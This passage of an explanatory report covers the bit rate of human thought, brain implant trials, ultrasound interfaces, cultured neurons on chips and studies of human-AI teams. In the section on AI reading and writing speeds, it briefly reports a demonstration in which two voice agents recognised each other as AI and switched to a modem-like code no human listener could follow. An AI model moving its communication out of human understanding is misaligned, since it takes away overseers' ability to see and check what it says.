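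The ratio depends on where one measures. At 50 spikes a second and 2 bits per spike, the million fibres of an optic nerve could carry 10^8 bits per second, a tenth of the rounded figure for the cones. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of 10^7, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. By that estimate, the brain discards all but one bit in a million.

Discarding so much information is understandable in itself. AlexNet, an early image classifier, reduces a 1.2-million-bit photograph to one of 1,000 categories, or 10 bits. But it does this with 650,000 artificial neurons, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex, and the brain has room to run many such networks side by side. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. But someone who faces two tasks at once has to deal with the first before starting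 the second, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time.

Psychologists often attribute people's inability to work on more than one problem at a time to competition for some limited resource in the brain. Zheng and Meister point out that nobody has identified the resource. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions, and the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. They suggest that the brain handles one problem at a time because it evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister adds that the neurons may be needed for switching between tasks. A driver who glances from the road to the mirror to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits from each. Neither idea has had a proper experimental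 test.

### Would a direct link be faster?

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, said in 2018 that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They argue that bypassing the fingers would change little, because perception and movement run at about the same rate. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

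If they are right, faster electrodes would not speed up thought. But nobody has measured thought directly. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies, so there may be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. A stream thousands of times faster seems unlikely, because people were still slow with the cube and the cards when they only had to look and remember. Those results don't rule out a stream a few times faster.

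### What the critics say

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published the main scientific objection in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from tripping would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

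Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tries to put a number on movement. If 14 major joints can each take 10 positions and the observer checks them 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second

This estimate is higher than Zheng and Meister's method would give, because it treats every joint as independent and equally likely to be in any position. In reality, joints move together and can't move far in a tenth of a second. Even so, the true figure for a gymnast could easily be well above 10 bits per second. That rate would help someone control a robot body, but it would not obviously help anyone follow an argument faster, unless the brain could somehow use its capacity for balance to reason instead.

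Angle writes for Paradromics, which makes high-data-rate implants, so he has a commercial reason to defend them. But he accepts that human behaviour conveys well under 100 bits per second, and says this undermines stories in which implants free a fast mind from a slow body. He defends implants on two other grounds.

Angle first argues that people experience more than they report. In his imagined game, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when shown a picture of a cat and into the right hoop when shown a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the player also sees the animal, feels the ball and adjusts the throw. Zheng and Meister would answer that much of the apparent detail in vision is an illusion, since people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze and assume that the rest is equally sharp. Angle is surely right that a blind person who wants to see faces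 again would not accept a spoken description instead. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost a sense, but it isn't evidence about how fast anyone can think.

His other point, about engineering, is that recovering a small message can require recording far more data. A police camera has to photograph a car in high resolution to read its licence plate. A seven-character plate contains 56 bits at 8 bits per character, while a one-megapixel photograph at 8 bits per pixel contains 8 million. Brain signals pose a similar problem because they are noisy and spread out. An array of 1,000 electrodes, each recording 20,000 voltages a second at 10 bits per voltage, produces 2 × 10^8 bits per second, all of which may go towards recovering a message of 10 bits per second. Jiang, who has no product to sell, makes the same argument. Implants may well need far more electrodes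 to reach the speed of ordinary speech reliably, but the size of the raw data stream doesn't measure how fast the person is communicating.

### How fast AI systems read and write

The same yardstick gives a rough comparison with AI. The table counts 1.4 tokens per word, 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character. The rates for the B200 chip are for the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier single-user example, and the reading rate assumes that the chip sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed:

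| Reader or writer | Words per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typist | 2 | 10 |
| Person listening to a talk | 2.7 | 13 |
| Person reading non-fiction | 4 | 20 |
| Model writing for one user on a B200 | 57 | 290 |
| Model writing for one user on Groq's chips | 210 | 1,100 |
| Model reading a prompt on one B200 | 6,400 | 32,000 |

A person would need seven hours to read a 100,000-word book, while the model would need about 16 seconds, or somewhat more because long texts require extra computation. A company can also divide the reading among as many copies of the model as its chips can run.

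These rates measure only how fast text is processed, and a model can read 2,000 files in minutes and still miss the fact that matters. Much of what a reasoning model writes is also intermediate work that nobody needs to see. But machines don't have to use human language with one another. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched from English to a modem-like code that no human listener could follow.

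### Three possible bottlenecks

A person working with AI could be slow at taking in information, thinking about it, or giving it out, and an implant would not help equally with each.

Implants have already begun to help people who cannot move or speak, and whose output is severely limited, to communicate faster. Healthy people have less to gain, because dictation, at 13 bits per second, is already about three times as fast as average typing. An implant might match that speed silently, and might exceed it somewhat by predicting the next words. But it would have to distinguish the words a person means to send from those the person is only reading, imagining or suppressing. Jiang points out that the user has to select and confirm what goes out, which takes time however many electrodes there are.

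Faster output would also save less time than one might expect. *Leverage Laws* (2026) gives a formula for the length of an exchange between a person and an AI agent:

time = (bits from the person ÷ output rate) + (bits from the agent ÷ input rate)

Suppose someone types a 200-word request and reads an 1,800-word reply. At 1 bit per character, the request is 1,000 bits, which an expert typist can type in 100 seconds. The reply is 9,000 bits, which takes 450 seconds to read at 20 bits per second. Making the typing instant would cut the total from 550 seconds to 450, while doubling the reading speed would cut it to 325.

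**Input.** Reading faster would therefore be worth more, but the eyes don't limit reading speed. They already send the brain at least 10^7 bits per second, half a million times the rate at which people read. The brain discards most of this, so an implant that sent it more would help little, except in people whose eyes or ears don't work.

A more ambitious implant would write knowledge directly into memory. Jiang thinks this would fail for physical skills. A pianist's brain activity is tuned to one pair of hands, so copying it into someone with different hands and habits would not produce a pianist, though stimulation might speed up practice. He leaves open whether facts and concepts could be written in directly, and measurements of reading speed cannot settle that question.

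The evidence mostly places the bottleneck in central thought, where an implant that only reads and writes signals would help least. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) proposes that human symbolic thought is inherently serial because all of it passes through a common pathway that can perform only one operation at a time. If so, relieving the bottleneck would mean changing how the brain thinks or leaving more of the thinking to the machine.

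Slow communication hinders people less when they give a machine instructions than when they check its results. An expert typist can enter "Prove the Riemann hypothesis", which is 28 characters, in about three seconds. The instruction can be this short because it relies on a great deal of shared knowledge. If the resulting proof ran to 17 million lines, reading it would take years.

Nobody knows what in the brain causes the serial limit, so nobody can be certain that it is permanent. An experiment could test whether the limit is in the brain, as Zheng and Meister argue. If someone who speaks normally could send 100 bits per second of deliberate, error-free text through an implant, that would show the bottleneck was in the mouth and fingers instead.

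## Experiments that connect living neurons to electronics

Most experiments that join neurons to electronics read signals from the brain to replace lost speech or movement. The best-documented user, who can no longer speak clearly, sends about 5 bits per second of text through his brain implant, and nobody has yet reached 100. Other experiments send signals to the nervous system to replace a lost sense, and a few research groups grow neurons on chips and try to make them compute.

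### How an implant turns brain signals into text

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man who used a speech implant for nearly two years. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023, and he has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The neurons that would move his lips and tongue still fire when he tries to talk. The implant turns that activity into text in four steps:

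1. **Electrodes.** Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Each electrode is 1.5 millimetres long. The system measures the voltage at every electrode 30,000 times a second, which makes 7.7 million measurements a second.
2. **Spike features.** Software filters out slow changes in voltage and keeps the fast ones that spikes produce. For each electrode it counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold and measures the total power of the fast signal. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
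3. **Phoneme probabilities.** A neural network takes in these numbers. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability for each of the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English, and for silence.
4. **Language model.** A program searches for the likeliest sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Words appear on a screen as the man speaks. When he stops, a larger language model compares the best candidates and settles on a sentence, typically after about two seconds.

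The last step combines two kinds of evidence:

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words)

Suppose the man tries to say "a bowl of ice cream", and the brain signals fit "I scream" twice as well as "ice cream". If "ice cream" is 20 times as likely to follow "a bowl of", the program still prints "ice cream", because the combined odds favor it 10 to 1.

He averaged 56 words a minute in everyday use, or 4.7 bits per second at 1 bit per character. A rough calculation shows how much the language model contributes. English words average about four phonemes, so he attempted about 3.7 phonemes a second. If all 39 phonemes were equally likely, each would carry 5.3 bits, and a decoder without a language model would have to extract about 20 bits per second from his neurons. With a perfect model of English, the neurons would need to supply only 4.7 of those bits.

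The language model can also make mistakes read as good English, so a listener might not notice them. For example, the man rated the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct.

### How well it works

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and he kept a full-time job. Without the implant, he communicated at 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and at 6.8 through people who had learned to understand his speech. The implant was more than eight times as fast as either method.

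The best figures for speed and accuracy come from different conditions. With the newest decoder, the system got 99.2 per cent of words right when the participant read out prompted sentences. In such tests he averaged only 31 words a minute when he voiced his words. Mouthing them silently was less tiring and raised his speed to 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. In everyday use, 53 per cent of his sentences came out perfectly at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent that were wrong. The figure of 4.7 bits per second does not account for these errors, so it is slightly too high.

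He could also move a cursor by imagining hand movements. Researchers measure cursor control with a grid of squares, in which each correct click earns log₂(N − 1) bits for N squares and each wrong click cancels a correct one. On a grid of 196 squares, a correct click earns 7.6 bits. He reached 2.9 bits per second, or one net correct click every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he reached only 0.8 bits per second on the same grid. With 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second against 1.7, and he kept using it to operate the system's menus.

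Other implants let people type by attempting to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a study from the same trial in which one of two participants reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. That system also passes its output through a language model. Neuralink says its users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review by Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025), the fastest speech implant reached 78 words a minute but could produce only 1,024 different words.

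| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Finger typing, Brown University | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant, Card and colleagues, voiced prompts | 31 | 2.6 |
| Finger typing, Neuralink's figure | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average person at a keyboard | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant, Card and colleagues, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant with 1,024 words | 78 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |

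The best implants are therefore about as fast as an average typist.

### The company trials

Few people have had an implant of this kind. Dohle and colleagues counted 80 worldwide at the end of 2024, and in October 2026 Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) put the number at about a hundred. Companies describe their own users mostly in announcements and videos, which give far less detail than Card and colleagues gave about one man.

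Neuralink has the most users. Its implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts the implant's flexible electrode threads into the brain. In November 2026 the company said it had more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman adds in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink did not disclose how many people the trial would include or how long it would last.

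Neuralink's strongest performance claim is that one participant controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second in his first week. The company says healthy people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. In 2017 the best of three volunteers in a Stanford University study reached 3.7, so the best reported rate has roughly tripled in nine years. In 2024 Musk expected to exceed the record "by orders of magnitude" in the years to come, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. So far, however, the best users have only matched people using an ordinary mouse. This weakly supports Zheng and Meister's prediction, because a cursor task also requires the user to see each target and react to it.

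Neuralink began a speech trial called VOICE around the start of 2026. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes its second participant, Kenneth Shock, who has ALS. He trained the decoder by speaking aloud, then mouthing words, and finally imagining speech without moving. The company admitted that speed and accuracy still needed work. In November, engineers tested new functions with one participant, who phoned his wife in a synthetic voice and gave instructions to Grok, an AI agent. The system also learned to detect when he wanted to speak, which had previously required a physical button. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink published no detailed data on speed, accuracy or reliability. The company aims to reach 140 words a minute, two and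 a half times the everyday rate of Card and colleagues' participant.

**Synchron**'s implant doesn't require opening the skull. Doctors push a mesh tube covered in electrodes up through the jugular vein until it rests in a blood vessel over the motor cortex. This took a median of 20 minutes in a six-person trial. None of the participants had a serious device-related problem with the brain or blood vessels within a year, Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reported. They could use the device to point and click, but no one has shown that it can decode fluent speech. In 2026 the company stopped enrolling people in a trial of its second, fully wireless version because of a fault in the cable that carries signals away from the electrodes. Synchron said the fault affected performance but did not endanger patients, according to Infobae's *Synchron,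 rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026).

In June 2026, **Paradromics** implanted a device in its first long-term participant, a woman whose disease has left her speech hard to understand. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that the device has more than 400 electrodes and that the company plans to enrol ten people. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that she had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. It quoted two utterances that the system decoded perfectly but gave no overall error rate or speed, so readers can't compare the result with Card and colleagues'.

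Paradromics advertises a rate of more than 200 bits per second on its *Clinical Study* page. It obtained that figure before its first long-term human implant, by playing tones to sheep and using activity in their auditory cortex to work out which tones they had heard. The figure therefore measures the hardware's performance, not how fast a person could send messages.

**Precision Neuroscience** makes a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain. The FDA has cleared the current, temporary version to record for up to 30 days, according to Precision Neuroscience (2026). More than 100 patients have had one, many of them during brain surgery. In October the company described over 180 hours of recordings from 70 of these patients, an average of about two and a half hours each. It hopes that pooling data from many brains will show what each region does in detail,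 and it is still developing the permanent implant that would use this knowledge.

### An AI copilot for weak signals

People who don't want surgery can wear an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The skull weakens and blurs the signals, so control is poor. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to compensate with AI. Their system first estimates from the EEG how the user wants to move. A second program, the copilot, uses camera images to infer the user's likely goal and helps steer towards it.

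UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes tests in which three healthy people and one man paralysed from the waist down moved a cursor to targets on a screen, then used a robotic arm to move four blocks. The AI copilot made the healthy participants 2.1 times as fast with the cursor and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He could finish the block task only with the copilot, taking about six and a half minutes, and his success rate with it was 93 per cent. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain called the work a preliminary proof of concept, which seems fair with only one paralysed participant.

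The copilot supplied most of the control. Suppose the man had to indicate one of four blocks and one of four places for each move. That is 4 bits a move and 16 bits for the whole task, or 0.04 bits per second. When a camera shows the copilot where the blocks are, the user has to provide very little other information. This is good for disabled people, because better AI can make a poor interface useful without better electrodes. But speed on the task is then a poor measure of how much the brain contributed.

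### Sending information into the brain

Devices that send signals into the nervous system have a longer and more successful history, mostly with the senses. More than a million people have received a cochlear implant. A processor splits sound into frequency bands, and each band controls an electrode in the inner ear that stimulates the hearing nerve. About 22 electrodes replace some 3,500 sensory cells, yet many users can hold a telephone conversation. Music usually sounds poor. The implant sits outside the brain and works partly because the brain gradually learns to interpret its crude signal.

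*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz et al., 2025) describes a trial of a 2-millimetre chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels, implanted under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision. Special glasses filmed the scene and projected it onto the chip in infrared light. After a year, 26 of the 32 people tested could read meaningfully smaller letters. The glasses can also magnify the image, so the improvement was not due to the chip alone.

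If the eye or optic nerve is beyond repair, an implant has to stimulate the visual cortex directly. In a 2021 study led by Eduardo Fernández, a blind woman had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. She saw points of light and could recognise some letters from their pattern. This is far from ordinary sight, which relies on about a million nerve fibres from each eye.

Artificial touch has improved the control of machines. Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, worked with a paralysed man who could already move a robotic arm through an implant. When they also stimulated his sensory cortex to signal that the robotic hand was touching something, his median time on a set of grasping tasks fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. With the added sensation, he could tell that he had a firm grip sooner than he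 could by sight alone.

Implants have come closest to improving thought by improving memory. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. They recorded the activity that accompanied successful memories in each patient, then stimulated the hippocampus with a similar pattern during later tests. Scores for remembering pictures rose by about 35 per cent. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) found that simpler stimulation of the same area made memory worse, so timing and pattern seem to matter a great deal. Neither study used stimulation to give patients information they had not learned themselves.

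No implant has been shown to improve reasoning in a healthy person, and researchers have had little chance to test this because the people in these trials had a disease or injury that justified the surgery. Researchers have tested weak currents through the scalp, which carry less risk, on many healthy volunteers. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions with one common method and found no reliable effect on thinking, though others disputed how they had combined the results. In 2025 Zacharopoulos and colleagues reported that several days of stimulation helped some healthy adults learn arithmetic, mainly those with weaker connections between two brain regions. This result does not show that stimulation improves reasoning in general.

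### Obstacles

The risk of surgery is easier to justify for someone who cannot speak than for someone who wants to work faster. It is also poorly known. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists neurological complications, wound problems and device changes in published trials, and warns that the groups are small and sometimes overlap. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) repeats the company's statement, made when it had 21 participants, that none had suffered a serious adverse event related to the device. Even if that is right, it is statistically compatible with a true risk of up to 13 per cent:

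1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.13

For Synchron's six participants, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39 per cent on the risk. The true risks are probably much lower, but only larger trials can show that.

**Scarring and movement.** The brain shifts slightly inside the skull, and a stiff electrode irritates the surrounding tissue. Immune cells and glia gradually wrap the electrode in a scar, which pushes it away from the neurons it is meant to record. Flexible threads reduce the irritation but can slip out. In Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, a number of threads came out of the brain within weeks, and his cursor control got worse. After engineers changed the software, he exceeded his original speed, as Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reported, although Musk put the share of threads still working at only 10 to 15 per cent.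 Card and colleagues had more encouraging results in one participant, with more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array still picking up spikes after 19 months. Nobody can tell from one person how common that is, or whether the signals would last for decades.

If each of the 256 electrodes in Card and colleagues' study recorded one neuron, the implant sampled about one in 340 million of the brain's neurons. This is enough to decode speech because many neurons in a small area take part in moving the mouth. Abstract thought involves much more of the brain. Stevenson and Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about 70 years. Newer probes have recorded more neurons in animals than this trend predicted, but surgeons can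 implant only a limited number of them in a person's brain.

Engineers try not to warm brain tissue by more than about 1 °C, so an implant can use only a little power. Suppose a radio needs a billionth of a joule to send a bit. Sending every voltage reading from 1,000 electrodes, at 2 × 10^8 bits per second, would take 0.2 watts, which is a lot for a small device in the head. A million electrodes would take 200 watts, ten times what the whole brain uses. So the implant has to discard most of the data before transmitting, which it could do by reporting only spikes. If each electrode picked up 10 spikes a second and each spike took 20 bits to report, 1,000 electrodes would produce 2 × 10^5 bits per second, a thousandth of the full rate.

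No two people have the same arrangement of neurons near their electrodes, so each needs a decoder trained on their own signals. Recordings also drift from day to day. Card and colleagues' software adjusted itself in the background each day, and full training on the man's earlier recordings took 24 to 36 hours on one graphics chip. Brown University's typists needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration, which suggests that this is the obstacle better software is most likely to overcome.

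A speech decoder must also produce no output when its user isn't trying to speak. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t put words in my mouth*, recorded from five epilepsy patients and trained a program to recognise syllables they spoke. The program sometimes reacted when the patients were only listening to someone else. A classifier trained on both speaking and listening could distinguish the two, so the fault looks correctable.

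### Merge Labs: ultrasound and molecules

Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million and is backed by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to avoid putting anything into brain tissue. The company says on its website that it is developing ways to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to exchange information by ultrasound, according to TASS's *Финансируемая OpenAI компания хочет «объединить» мозг и компьютер без чипа*.

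Ultrasound can read brain activity because active neurons receive more blood. Sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells, and a computer turns the echoes into a map of blood flow. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives the method's resolution as about 0.1 millimetres. The images are much sharper than EEG, and one probe can cover far more of the brain than an electrode array. But blood flow takes 1 to 2 seconds to respond. Card and colleagues' participant attempted four to seven phonemes in that time, so blood flow would blur them together. The method seems better suited to slower signals, such as which action a person intends or what they are paying attention to.

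The same ultrasound waves can also excite or inhibit neurons. According to Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026), waves of suitable strength do this by causing tiny changes in pressure, with a focus a few millimetres wide at best. A few cubic millimetres of cortex contain more than 100,000 neurons, so ultrasound alone could shift a region's activity but could not write a detailed pattern into it.

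Molecules might solve both problems. Mikhail Shapiro, one of Merge's founders, is known for researching gas vesicles, hollow protein shells that scatter sound. Cells given the right genes can make these shells and become visible to ultrasound. Other researchers have added proteins that make neurons respond to ultrasound, a method called sonogenetics. If neurons carried a molecule that produced a detectable signal when they fired, a device would not have to wait for blood flow to change. But Merge would have to deliver new genes safely to a great many neurons, and it has not publicly explained how it plans to use molecules in people.

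Published results cover only the simpler parts of the plan. Infobae reported that several of the company's founders previously worked at the non-profit Forest Neurotech, whose team used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries. Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to choose among up to eight directions through an ultrasound interface. Choosing one of eight directions every two seconds would convey 1.5 bits per second, about half the rate of Card and colleagues' cursor.

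The skull remains an obstacle to ultrasound imaging because bone distorts the sound. Researchers have captured their best ultrasound images of human brain activity through a gap in the bone or a plastic window. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows a detailed three-dimensional image of blood vessels in a living person with an intact skull, but the image maps anatomy rather than thoughts. Avvenire reports that Merge is leaning towards hardware beneath the skull, which would still require surgery, and that solid results are realistically more than a decade away.

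### Neurons grown on chips

Some researchers grow neurons from stem cells on top of electrodes instead of connecting a machine to a person's brain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan et al., 2022) describes the best-known experiment, which grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to a simple version of Pong, a game in which a paddle has to hit a ball.

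Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the cells. The software moved the paddle up or down by comparing activity in different parts of the culture. After a hit, the cells received a short, regular signal, and after a miss, four seconds of random stimulation. The idea was that neurons change their connections in ways that make their input more predictable, so the culture would learn to avoid misses. Its rallies became longer within about five minutes of play, though it still missed often. Cultures without this feedback did not improve in the same way.

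The title's claim of sentience drew a reply from Balci and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which objected that Kagan and colleagues had defined the word so broadly that it lost its usual meaning of being able to feel. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a slab of polymer gel containing no cells to Pong, and the gel's accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent as charged particles moved around inside it. Some improvement at Pong is therefore possible without anything like a brain, which makes the neurons' improvement look less remarkable, although the neurons responded to feedback and the gel received none.

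Supporters point out that neurons learn from little experience. Khajehnejad and colleagues, from the same group, compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement learning programs and found that the cells improved more over the same small number of games. This is an advantage when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, but a game of Pong takes little of either, and programs of the same kind play it better than people after enough practice.

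Organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue, have also done modest computing tasks. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, Cai and colleagues (2023) converted recordings of eight men saying Japanese vowels into pulses, sent them to an organoid, and trained ordinary software to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose from about 51 per cent to 78 per cent over two days, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Conventional programs score above 95 per cent on a very similar test with nine speakers.

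In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs, which had run the Pong experiment, began selling a biological computer called the CL1 for about $35,000. It contains human neurons, a chip, and equipment that feeds the cells and controls their temperature. In early 2026 the company showed neurons on a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. New Scientist reported that an independent developer had set this up in about a week, and that the cells did better than random play but far worse than good human players. Doom is much more complicated than Pong, so this is progress. However, conventional learning software helped translate between the game and the cells, and it may have done much of the learning. Replacing the cells' spikes with random ones and measuring how much worse the system plays would test this.

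The usual argument for such machines is that neurons need very little energy. If cultured neurons use as much as those in a brain, 800,000 of them need about 0.2 milliwatts:

20 watts × 800,000 ÷ 86 billion = 0.0002 watts

Keeping cultured neurons alive takes far more power than the neurons themselves use. Cortical Labs says a rack of 30 CL1 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts each, which is more than an entire human brain uses. A cheap microcontroller drawing a few milliwatts can play Pong almost perfectly, because the program only has to compare the height of the ball with the height of the paddle. Larger cultures would spread the power needed for life support over more cells, but growers would then have to supply oxygen to the middle of the tissue, as blood vessels do in a brain. The CL1 keeps its cells alive for up to six months, after which the owner has to train new ones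 because no one can copy what a culture has learned.

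## Trials of people and AI working together without implants

Very few people have a brain implant, but anyone with a phone can work on a task with an AI system. Such pairs are the only human-machine hybrid now in wide use, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on them. Whether the pairing helps depends on whether the pair is compared with the person alone or the AI alone. For example, a doctor who diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly might reach 80 per cent with the help of an AI system, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the 90 per cent the system achieves by itself.

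Researchers call it augmentation when a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either alone. Augmentation is enough to justify using the AI wherever law or ethics requires a person to decide. Whether people can keep up with AI depends on synergy, because without it anyone who cared only about the result would leave the person out.

### Chess teams

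In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in Spain in which he and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could each consult a chess program. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. The programs calculated tactics better than either man, so Kasparov's advantage in tactics no longer helped him.

Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their win to how they managed their machines, including how they chose which positions each program should examine more deeply. By 2006, desktop programs could beat the world champion, but adding a person still improved play for some years. In a large freestyle tournament in 2014, teams of people and computers won 53 games and programs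 playing alone won 42, though the totals also depend on how many of each entered.

It is hard to say exactly when people stopped contributing. The best chess players are rated about 2,850 and the best programs above 3,600. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 750 points means the weaker side would score little more than 1 point in 100 games. A player that much weaker than the program will usually be wrong to overrule it. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow programs, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. A few experts may still add something that doesn't show in the results, but it can't be much.

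### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare tests with different scoring, they measured differences in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

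The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. One experiment they cite used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

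In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. If they are right, stronger AI will make synergy rarer unless people also get better at judging when to trust it.

Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (−0.27) and better when creating something (+0.19). The creative gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it differed significantly from the loss in decisions. Creative tasks may suit pairs because a person can supply the idea and leave routine details to the machine.

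Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Again, people working with AI scored higher than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 70 per cent of people without it.

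Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update could be used to test synergy, because the rest didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks the loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. More fundamentally, both analyses exclude tasks that neither partner can do alone, where a pair might be most valuable. They also cover only published experiments, which lag well behind the newest models.

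### When a weaker partner helps

If one judge answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, another answers 70 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent of the questions. Only the stronger judge is right on 27 per cent, only the weaker on 7 per cent, and neither on 3 per cent.

When they disagree, the stronger judge is right 27 times out of 34. Without further information, the best policy is therefore to follow the stronger judge every time, which gives 90 per cent, and the weaker judge contributes nothing. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives only 80 per cent. If the pair always knew who was right, it would score 97 per cent. In general,

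team accuracy = 63 + 27a + 7b per cent

where a is how often the team sides with the stronger judge when only that judge is right, and b is the same for the weaker judge. If a is below 74 per cent, the team cannot beat the stronger judge even if b is perfect.

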